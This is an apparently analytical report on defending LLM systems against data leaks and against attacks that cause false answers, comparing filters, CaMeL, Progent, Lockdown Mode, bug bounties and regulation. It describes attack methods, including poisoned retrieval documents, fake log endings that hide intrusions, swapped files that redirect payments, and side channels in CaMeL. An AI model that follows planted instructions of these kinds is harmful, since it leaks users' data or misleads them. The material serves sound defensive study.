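A perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Sadasivan and colleagues tested one against their BEAST jailbreaks in early 2024. They measured the perplexity of every unaltered request in AdvBench and blocked any attack prompt that scored above the highest of these. On Vicuna-7B, the filter cut BEAST's success rate from 89% to 70% after one minute of searching. After two minutes, the rate was 96% without the filter and still 70% with it. The success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to write its jailbreaks, fell less, from 46% to 40%.

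This threshold was too strict for most services. AdvBench consists of short English requests, while real users also send code, misspelled text and mixtures of languages. An operator would have to raise the threshold to let those through, which would also let more attacks through.

A perplexity filter flags unusual wording, so it helps against near-nonsense strings, whether the attacker wants a secret or a wrong answer. It does little against fluent attacks of either kind. BEAST's suffixes often passed such filters. SECA's rewordings, which read like ordinary questions, should be even harder to filter, as should a plain request to repeat the system prompt or a false but well-written web page.

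Other filters use a model trained to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of twelve published defences, including such filters and special training against injections. The original reports for most of these defences gave attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Against the older model Claude Opus 4.5, injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds defences outside the model, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but these figures come from others.

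### Checks on the output

An operator usually knows its own secrets, so a program can compare each reply with a list of them, without judging whether the reply is true or useful. This works best for secrets like account numbers, because the program can ignore spaces and punctuation and look for the digits.

Prose is harder for a filter to match. In the system prompt experiment, a filter looked for the prompt's own words, and attackers got around it by asking for the text in an altered form. Such a filter would also miss most of what RAGCrawler collects, because that attack uses ordinary questions instead of requests for copies.

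Fact-checking a reply requires a source of truth, and an operator who had a complete and reliable one could have the system answer from it directly. Partial sources still help. Software could compare every drug a chatbot recommends with a list of drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy, which would have caught the advice to take thalidomide. Most questions people ask have no such list to check against.

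A program can check whether a reply agrees with the documents the system retrieved. Sharma and colleagues' judge model did this fairly well, with scores of 0.80 and 0.86 for agreement with two people, where 1 is perfect. But this check can't detect when the documents themselves are false. When PoisonedRAG makes a model name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, the reply would pass because it agrees with the planted text.

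False summaries can also be hard to catch because they may mislead by omission. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that summarise computer logs for security staff. The attacker inserted text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict that the activity was harmless. With only simple defences, 96% of the attacks made the model leave out the real intrusion, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act. The summaries almost never explicitly called the activity harmless, so a check for such statements would have missed nearly all of the attacks. Restricting the model to fixed forms of output reduced the success rate to 38%. The remaining attacks worked because the model could still choose a form that made the log look harmless.

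### Limits on what the system can reach

The surest way to protect a secret is to keep it away from the model. The limits on prompts, searches and connected accounts described earlier do this, and they work however an attacker words the request. They don't make answers more accurate, and a model with access to fewer documents may give worse answers.

An operator can also limit what an agent does. The program Progent checks each tool call against rules, written by a language model, about what the task requires. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that tried to make the harmful action look authorised did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, though disguising the action may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out. With Progent, the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks,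 down from 45.2% without it, and needed about fifteen times as many model calls.

Another approach is to separate untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. Willison describes a design in which a separate model call reads each file and returns only yes or no for whether it is relevant. Ordinary software then collects the files marked relevant and sends them. An attacker who plants text in a file can't use it to make the assistant send a different file, but can still cause a wrong answer about whether that file is relevant.

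### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025, takes this kind of separation much further. It builds on software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal for an assistant with two models. In his design, a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, and a privileged model that never reads that text can use tools.

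In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in his own design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can add text to the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

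CaMeL therefore tracks the data as well as protecting the plan. If a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, it goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that gets the email, extracts an address and sends a reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
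3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so the label marks it as untrusted, and anything derived from the address gets the same mark.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a security policy checks the recipient. If the user already trusts that address, the interpreter sends the message. If not, the software can ask the user or block it.

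An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the email. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues point out in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that the instruction can only change the value that the quarantined model returns. Their system also checks the program before it runs and can reject one that, for instance, disconnects a computer without first getting approval.

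The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests covering office work, Slack messages, banking and travel, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

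Strict policies can reduce task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the sixteen banking tasks with two newer models and three attempts at each task. The table shows the results with the policy checks off and on. The first two columns show the number of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last two show the number of attacks blocked in the runs that finished.

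| Model | Tasks, checks off | Tasks, checks on | Attacks blocked, checks off | Attacks blocked, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 239 of 240 | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 378 of 382 | 357 of 357 |

Separating the two models blocked nearly every attack by itself. Turning on the policy checks stopped the few that remained, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks. The benchmark probably makes the policies look less useful than they are. In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so the plan alone stopped the attack. A real attacker would aim at tasks that already send money or messages.

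CaMeL can also leak information through which steps a program runs. Garby and colleagues describe a program that skips a change to a variable when an account balance is high. Because the interpreter never runs the change, it doesn't label the variable as secret, even though the variable's value reveals something about the balance. Information can also leak when software restarts a program that the policy has blocked. Whether the policy blocks a program can depend on secret data, so an attacker who causes many restarts could learn the secret one bit at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that in a version of CaMeL for several cooperating agents, untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan runs, and therefore what an outsider sees.

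CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop injected text from producing a misleading summary. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the program gets the email, has the quarantined model summarise it and displays the result. The user is allowed to read the summary, so the policies don't block it. A hidden instruction in the email can't forward the user's mail, but it can make the summary false, as happened with the security logs.

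The same weakness can affect actions if the user tells an agent to do what a document says. Garby and colleagues built an agent with similar protections, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's evaluation also included a successful attack of this kind, which its designers regard as outside its scope. To stop such an attack, a system would have to detect that the file's contents were suspicious, and information about who may read what doesn't help with that.

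CaMeL still gives integrity some protection, though it protects an agent's actions much better than its text. If a hidden instruction tries to change the recipient of a payment, and the user never asked the agent to take a recipient from that source, the plan or the policy can block the change.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode restricts the ways data can get out but doesn't remove the untrusted text. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is an optional setting that disables features by fixed rules, so its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

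In Lockdown Mode, according to OpenAI's help page for the setting, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, may not show images in ordinary responses, and can't download files for analysis. Agent Mode and Deep Research are off. These restrictions block the methods behind ShadowLeak, which used Deep Research, and EchoLeak, which used an image in another company's assistant.

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode and connected it to the "lethal trifecta", his name for the three conditions that such a theft requires. The setting mainly removes the outgoing channel. In company-managed workspaces, however, administrators still choose which connected apps to allow, and an app that can write to a place outsiders can see can still leak data. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that leaks can't happen, and according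 to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), it fixed one on September 18, 2026.

OpenAI's help page warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still "cause an incorrect answer". Lockdown Mode may also add errors, because the stored web pages it relies on can be out of date. Old pages hardly matter for a question about history, but they could lead to a wrong answer about today's share price.

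### Agreement, citations and human review

A system without a source of truth can look for signs that an answer is unreliable, for example by rewording the user's question several times, answering each version separately and comparing the results. This would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's inconsistent guesses about a birthday.

If each wording independently had a 10% chance of producing the same mistake, a majority vote over five wordings would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Real errors are less independent. Sharma and colleagues' 2026 results still suggest that voting could help against harmful rewordings, because the models had answered many of the affected questions faithfully in their original wording. Those results measure only the attack, and a system's own rewordings could also introduce mistakes.

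Rewording the question does little against a planted document, because every version leads the system to the same false text. The attack in PoisonedRAG usually succeeded even with paraphrased questions, so the answers to different wordings would agree and still be wrong.

Comparing sources is more promising here. In Korn's 2026 experiment, comparing thousands of texts instead of reading ten cut the success rate of the stronger attack by about 70%, though much of that drop may be due to the number of texts. The sources have to be independent, because a program that counts pages would treat every repetition of a false claim as further support, as may have happened with the hot dog contest.

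Citations let readers judge a claim's source. They work well against invented facts, because the reader finds that the cited page is missing or doesn't support the answer. They work less well against planted claims, because the page exists and supports the answer. A reader who opens the link can still see who benefits from the claim, for instance when the page is a blog post in which a company ranks itself first, but the answer misleads readers who don't open it.

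A person can also review the system's work before it takes effect. CaMeL uses this for uncertain cases, but Willison warns that people who see constant requests for approval may start to accept all of them. Reviewing an answer is usually harder than approving a message. A user deciding whether a file may go to an unfamiliar address only needs to know who should have the file, while an analyst checking whether a summary of a log left out an intrusion has to read the log that the summary was meant to replace. Human review is therefore most useful for a few important answers, when the reviewer has the original evidence.

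### Whether secrets are really easier to protect

Leaks are arguably easier to stop than wrong answers, because a model can't reveal a secret it has never had. An operator can delete a password from a system prompt without losing anything, but deleting every document that might contain an error would leave the system without the facts it needs to answer questions.

This difference holds for passwords but not for many other secrets. An email assistant has to read private email, and a medical chatbot may need a patient's history. In these cases the secret is also information the model needs, so the operator can't remove it without making the system useless.

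Some facts don't need to pass through a model. If a customer asks for an account balance, the model can choose the lookup, and ordinary software can fetch the number from the bank's database and display it. The model might still choose the wrong account, but a hidden instruction in an email can't change the number. This defence works for prices, dates and other stored values, as long as the database is correct, but not for summaries or advice, where the model has to interpret what it reads.

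Even when a model must handle both private data and facts, leaks of text from a database or an inbox are easier to control than wrong answers. The operator decides who may see a file and can write that decision as a rule, which software can enforce without knowing what the file means. No such rule can settle whether a company is bankrupt or a treatment is safe. Even with access rules, information can still escape through paraphrases or through a program's choices. Memorised training text is harder to control this way because a model's weights carry no labels to show who may read each passage.

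### Defences that conflict

Most measures against leaks make a system less useful, as the results for CaMeL and Progent show. Refusals have the same drawback. A model that declines every question about a named person will leak few personal details, but it can't answer legitimate questions about public officials. Frequent refusals also make jamming attacks harder to notice.

Training a model to abstain when it is uncertain may help an attacker. An attacker who extracts a phone number often can't tell whether it is real, but it is more likely to be real if the model answers only when it is fairly confident. In OpenAI's comparison on factual questions, about 46% of the answers from a model that often abstained were correct, compared with about 24% from a model that rarely did. Those questions had public answers, but the same could happen with memorised private data. Developers who train a model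 to abstain therefore have more reason to remove private records from its training data.

An operator can detect leaks by planting decoy secrets, such as a false password in a system prompt or an invented customer in a database. If someone tries the password, the operator learns of the theft. The thief can't identify the decoy by repeating the attack and checking whether the outputs agree, because the model copies false text as reliably as true text.

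The model treats a decoy record, such as an invented customer, as real. If an employee asks how many customers live in Leeds, the decoy makes the count wrong, and the operator has in effect planted a false document in its own system. A decoy is safer if honest users have no reason to ask about it, as with the password to an unused account.

The table shows how each defence affects leaks and wrong answers.

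| Defence | Effect on leaks | Effect on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Reduces leaks of repeated training text | Little effect |
| Differential privacy | Limits leaks of any single training record | May add errors about rare facts, but limits the effect of a few false records |
| Unlearning | Reduces leaks of chosen training text, but may only hide it | Can suppress a known falsehood without supplying the truth |
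| Training to abstain | Doesn't stop leaks, and may help a thief trust the output | Reduces guesses, but not confident errors from planted text |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks some nonsense strings, but not fluent requests | Blocks some nonsense strings, but not fluent rewordings |
| Matching known secrets | Stops exact copies, but not paraphrases | No effect |
| Fact-checking | No effect | Catches errors that a reliable source covers |
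| Least access | Stops leaks of whatever the model can't reach | No direct benefit, and may remove useful information |
| CaMeL | Stops most leaks through tools, with some side channels | Stops many wrong actions, but not false summaries |
| Lockdown Mode | Closes many outgoing channels, without a guarantee | No protection, and stored pages may be out of date |
| Agreement across rewordings | No effect | Can reduce errors caused by wording, but not by planted text |
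| Agreement across independent sources | No effect | Reduces errors from planted text if enough true sources exist |
| Citations | No effect | Help readers who check them |
| Human review | Can stop a message to the wrong person | Can catch errors if the reviewer has the evidence and the time |
| Decoy secrets | Mislead thieves and help detect them | Can add errors if honest users receive them |

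## How defenders rank the two threats

Technology companies pay outside researchers to report flaws that leak data, but generally not to report false answers. Researchers and lawmakers rank the two threats less consistently, partly because models also give false answers when nobody is attacking them.

### What companies pay for

A bug bounty is a reward that a company offers to outsiders who find a security flaw and report it privately. The bounty's rules give a good idea of which flaws the company wants reported. The reward amounts are a rougher guide because they also depend on how hard a flaw is to find.

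In its criteria for generative AI, Google (2023) accepted attacks that recover sensitive training text word for word, but accepted system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. It excluded factually incorrect content produced "in your own session", such as hallucinations. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* had the same exclusion in March 2025.

The exclusion covered only errors in the attacker's own session. The same rules accepted prompt injections into tools whose responses affect decisions about other people. For example, a hidden instruction in a job application might make a screening tool rank that applicant above better ones. This would seem to qualify, even though the only harm comes from a wrong answer.

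In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists top rewards of $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data. Bonuses can raise the total to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google thus offered more for one kind of integrity violation than for a leak. But the higher reward is for tampering with accounts and stored data, and heise's report *Google* notes that researchers can't earn a reward just by making the AI hallucinate.

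The new programme also excludes prompt injection on its own, but accepts injections with certain effects, such as leaking data or secretly changing a victim's account. Researchers therefore have to show what an injection does to a victim.

Google's reason for excluding false and harmful content is partly practical. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report such content through the product itself, because those reports include the model version and the user's context, which Google's staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that Google considers false answers harmless, but it gives outside researchers less reason to look for them. Money attracts researchers' attention. At an invited event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and earned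 over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

The first of OpenAI's two bug bounty programmes covers ordinary security flaws, and OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. In a July 2024 copy of the programme's rules, OpenAI excluded hallucinations, including cases where the model only pretends to reveal a secret, explaining that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The leak through ChatGPT's package service was a discrete bug in this sense, because OpenAI could fix it by taking the service out of use.

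OpenAI (2026) announced the second programme, for safety flaws, in March. It accepts attacks in which an attacker's text makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information or take a harmful action, if they work at least half the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The announcement excludes jailbreaks and doesn't mention hallucinations. OpenAI may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. A planted document that reliably caused a dangerous false answer could meet the first condition, but the second is harder because nobody has a specific fix for a model that repeats false claims from a well-written page.

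Microsoft judges AI flaws largely by their consequences. Its severity classification includes altered inputs that make a model produce incorrect output, but the rating depends on how the product uses that output. EchoLeak, a flaw that could expose a user's emails and files, received a very high rating.

Companies offer bounties for some attacks on a model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer all ten test questions on biology and chemistry. Anthropic announced a similar bounty that year, with up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests.

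| Finding | Company and date of the rules | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing sensitive data | Google, October 2025 | $15,000 |
| Changing a victim's account or data | Google, October 2025 | $20,000 |
| Hijacking a victim's agent | OpenAI safety programme, March 2026 | $7,500 |
| Critical security flaw in a core product | OpenAI security programme, November 2026 | $30,000, or $100,000 if exceptional |
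| Universal jailbreak on biology and chemistry | OpenAI, 2025 | $25,000 |
| False answer in one's own session | Google, 2023 to March 2025 | None |

The jailbreak rewards suggest that a company can run a bounty for bad output if it can define success in advance. For targeted false answers, it could choose ten medical questions with settled answers, let researchers plant one web page, and pay for any page that reliably produces a dangerous reply. An untargeted bounty would be harder to run because models already make mistakes, so people could claim rewards for errors they had found rather than caused.

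### What researchers study and test

Security researchers have written far more about jailbreaks than about leaks or false answers. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to find every attack mentioned in 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. It counted only attacks on a model in use, not attacks on its training. The table shows its five categories of attack. It counted methods of searching for attacks, such as GCG, separately.

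| Category | Mentions | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 2,869 | 712 |
| Prompt injection | 472 | 192 |
| Service disruption | 134 | 49 |
| Information disclosure | 101 | 55 |
| Manipulating how the model picks its tokens | 82 | 44 |

Jailbreaking accounts for 78% of these mentions and information disclosure for less than 3%. These numbers measure how much researchers write about an attack, which depends on more than how dangerous the attack is. A jailbreak is easy to test on a public model, while studying email theft requires a realistic assistant with an inbox. Researchers also often mention well-known methods for comparison. GCG alone appears in 376 of the papers, under 29 names.

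The figure for information disclosure probably understates the attention researchers give to leaks. Iyer and colleagues also sorted 507 types of attack by the attacker's target and by the defence the attack gets around. They found no type that uses indirect prompt injection to steal information, although EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both did this. They describe the empty category as a gap in the papers, but two of the benchmarks they examined, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test for this kind of theft. They probably classed such attacks as hijacking, which contains 45 of their 49 types of indirect injection.

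The classification has no target category for false answers. Its four targets are getting around safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information and disrupting a service. Iyer and colleagues derived them from STRIDE, a checklist of threats that software engineers use. STRIDE includes tampering, which could cover a corrupted answer, but they use that category for attacks that make a model produce harmful content.

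They therefore had to put attacks that cause mistakes somewhere else, and they classified irrelevant distractions, including CatAttack's remark about cats, as service disruption. This makes some sense for CatAttack, which often made replies much longer and so more expensive. It fits poorly for a planted page that makes a chatbot recommend the wrong drug without making the reply slower or more expensive.

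False answers are missing partly because of the study's scope. Wang and colleagues have a category for incorrect or biased output, but the two examples in their summary table are corrupting a model's training data and its weights, which Iyer and colleagues excluded. However, false documents in a RAG database and harmful rewordings act on a model in use, so a more detailed classification could have included them.

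The collection of papers is also incomplete. Iyer and colleagues took it from a database of attacks and vulnerabilities that has no published rules for inclusion. When they checked 26 relevant attack papers cited by another survey, only eight were in the collection, although the techniques in the other 18 appeared in their classification. People who checked a sample of the automated classifications agreed with 92% of them, so the large gap between jailbreaks and leaks is unlikely to come from classification errors. The researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and so benefits when customers worry about untested attacks.

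Attention is slowly shifting towards agents. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the share of distinct attacks aimed at safety training fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. This shift probably leads to more research on both leaks and harmful actions, because an attacker who controls an agent can often cause either.

Benchmarks affect priorities too, since developers tend to improve what they measure. Four of the six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined test only attacks on safety training, and the other two, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test hijacked actions and stolen data. Developers usually measure false answers separately, with sets of ordinary questions such as SimpleQA. A model can do well on those questions and still repeat a claim from a page that an attacker planted. A security team may therefore assume that the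 accuracy team is handling false answers, while the accuracy team tests models only with ordinary questions and sources that no one has tampered with.

Surveys of people who build or use AI systems could show whether practitioners share researchers' priorities. Iyer and colleagues summarise a 2024 survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, which found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice. This applies to both kinds of attack, since many require a model's weights or a way to add files to a private database. The finding helps in judging how likely an attack is, but it is little help in judging which kind of harm practitioners fear more.

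### What standards and laws require

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes both threats in its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. In the 2025 edition, sensitive information disclosure is second and misinformation is ninth. Prompt injection, which can cause either, is first.

The entry on misinformation is mostly about hallucinations and people's excessive trust in them, and OWASP notes that these can do harm without an attacker. In one example, an attacker exploits an error without having to cause it. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of those names and wait for programmers to install it.

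Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both threats without ranking them. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and confidentiality attacks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so it doesn't apply to most general chatbots. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses.

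Privacy law attaches more definite consequences to leaks of personal data than to false output. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that discovers a breach normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Unauthorised changes to personal data also count as a breach, but a false answer that leaves the stored records unchanged normally doesn't.

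No general duty of this kind exists for false answers. Someone harmed by one usually has to bring a claim and show that the company is responsible. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the American radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement, but the journalist hadn't believed it.

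Neither case involved an attacker. If someone had planted the false information, the passenger's loss would have been the same, but the airline could have tried to shift some of the blame.

These legal differences could explain some of the companies' priorities even if leaks did no more harm than false answers. A company that leaks data must often report it quickly and may face a fine. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the user may suffer all the harm and never learn why the advice was wrong. Bounties reflect a company's own risks, which can differ a lot from its users' risks.

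### The case for each ranking

The best reason to rank leaks first is that they often can't be undone. A bank can change a stolen password, but nobody can make a published medical history secret again. The attacker can also keep the data and use it years later, and one flaw in a shared service can expose many people at once.

Leaks are also easier to prove. An investigator can compare the stolen file with the original or find the request that transmitted it. That gives engineers a specific fault to fix and lets them test whether the fix works. But text that appears to come from a model's training data may be invented, and data can leave through a channel nobody is monitoring.

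An untargeted attack on accuracy can be very hard to prove. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of questions wrong, and an attack raises this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an operator would need to check about 3,800 answers from before the attack and as many from during it. A targeted attack is easier to prove once someone suspects it, because the same false claim recurs and the document planted to cause it may still be online.

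The low number of known attacks on accuracy may understate the threat. Companies know less about a threat when they don't reward reports of it and can't easily distinguish it from ordinary error. The lack of known cases may then seem to justify spending little on defenses.

False answers can do more harm than most leaks. In a test by Lee and colleagues, some models under attack recommended thalidomide to a pregnant patient. Such advice could do her far more harm than the exposure of her email address. A lawyer who relies on a false statement of the law may miss a deadline that a court won't extend. People can correct an error before anyone acts on it, but after that the harm may be as irreversible as a leak.

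Another reason to give accuracy priority is that better sources and more careful reading also reduce ordinary errors, so a company benefits from this work even if nobody attacks. Leaks can also happen by accident, for instance when a model shows one customer another's details, but strict access rules should make this rare.

### An example with invented figures

An operator can compare the two threats by estimating the expected loss from each:

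expected loss = attempts × success rate × share undetected × harm.

Here "undetected" means nobody catches the attack in time to prevent the harm. A bank that discovers a leak the next day is too late to protect the data, but a patient given a false answer may still have time to check it.

The table uses invented figures to compare a bank's assistant that can read customers' accounts with a drug-information assistant that holds no personal records and can leak only its system prompt. Attempts are per year, and harm is the average cost to everyone affected when one attempt succeeds undetected.

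| Assistant and threat | Attempts | Success rate | Share undetected | Harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, leak | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Bank, false answer | 1,000 | 20% | 25% | $500 | $25,000 |
| Drug information, leak | 1,000 | 40% | 100% | $50 | $20,000 |
| Drug information, false answer | 100 | 20% | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Defenders cannot rank the two threats by experimental success rates alone. The bank should worry more about leaks, even though attacks on accuracy succeed ten times as often. For the drug-information assistant, false answers do fifty times as much harm as leaks, even though attackers try to induce them less often and succeed at a lower rate.

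The bank's ranking would reverse if a false answer cost more than $4,000 on average. This could happen if attackers got the assistant to give customers a fraudster's account number for a large payment, instead of confusing them about fees. The ranking would also reverse if the success rate for leaks fell below 0.25%. A defence as effective as Progent, which cut the success rate of injections about sixfold in one test, would reduce the expected loss from leaks to about $33,000. Leaks would still narrowly rank first, and the bank might do better to spend its next dollar on accuracy.

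The ranking for the drug-information assistant is less sensitive to most of the figures. Even two attempts a year to cause false answers would produce an expected loss of $20,000, the same as for leaks. The average harm would have to fall from $100,000 to below $2,000 to reverse the order.

The ranking could reverse more easily if the operator let the assistant search past conversations, in which patients describe their illnesses. With the same number of attempts and the same success rate, leaks would become the bigger threat once the average harm from each leak exceeded $2,500. An operator therefore has to repeat the estimate whenever it gives an assistant access to new data.

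The formula leaves out errors that no attacker caused. Suppose the drug-information assistant answers 100,000 questions a year and makes a dangerous mistake in 0.1% of them. If the same share went undetected as in the attacks, and each undetected mistake did the same harm, these 100 mistakes would cost $5 million, five times as much as the attacks. Halving all dangerous errors, including those caused by attacks, would then save $3 million a year, while stopping every attack but no ordinary mistakes would save $1 million.

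An average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. The bank's $200,000 a year could come from ten leaks of $20,000 each, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a single $200 million leak. The single leak could bankrupt a small bank, so the bank would have good reason to spend more on preventing it than the average alone would justify. A false claim that reaches thousands of patients through one popular source could be a disaster of the same kind.
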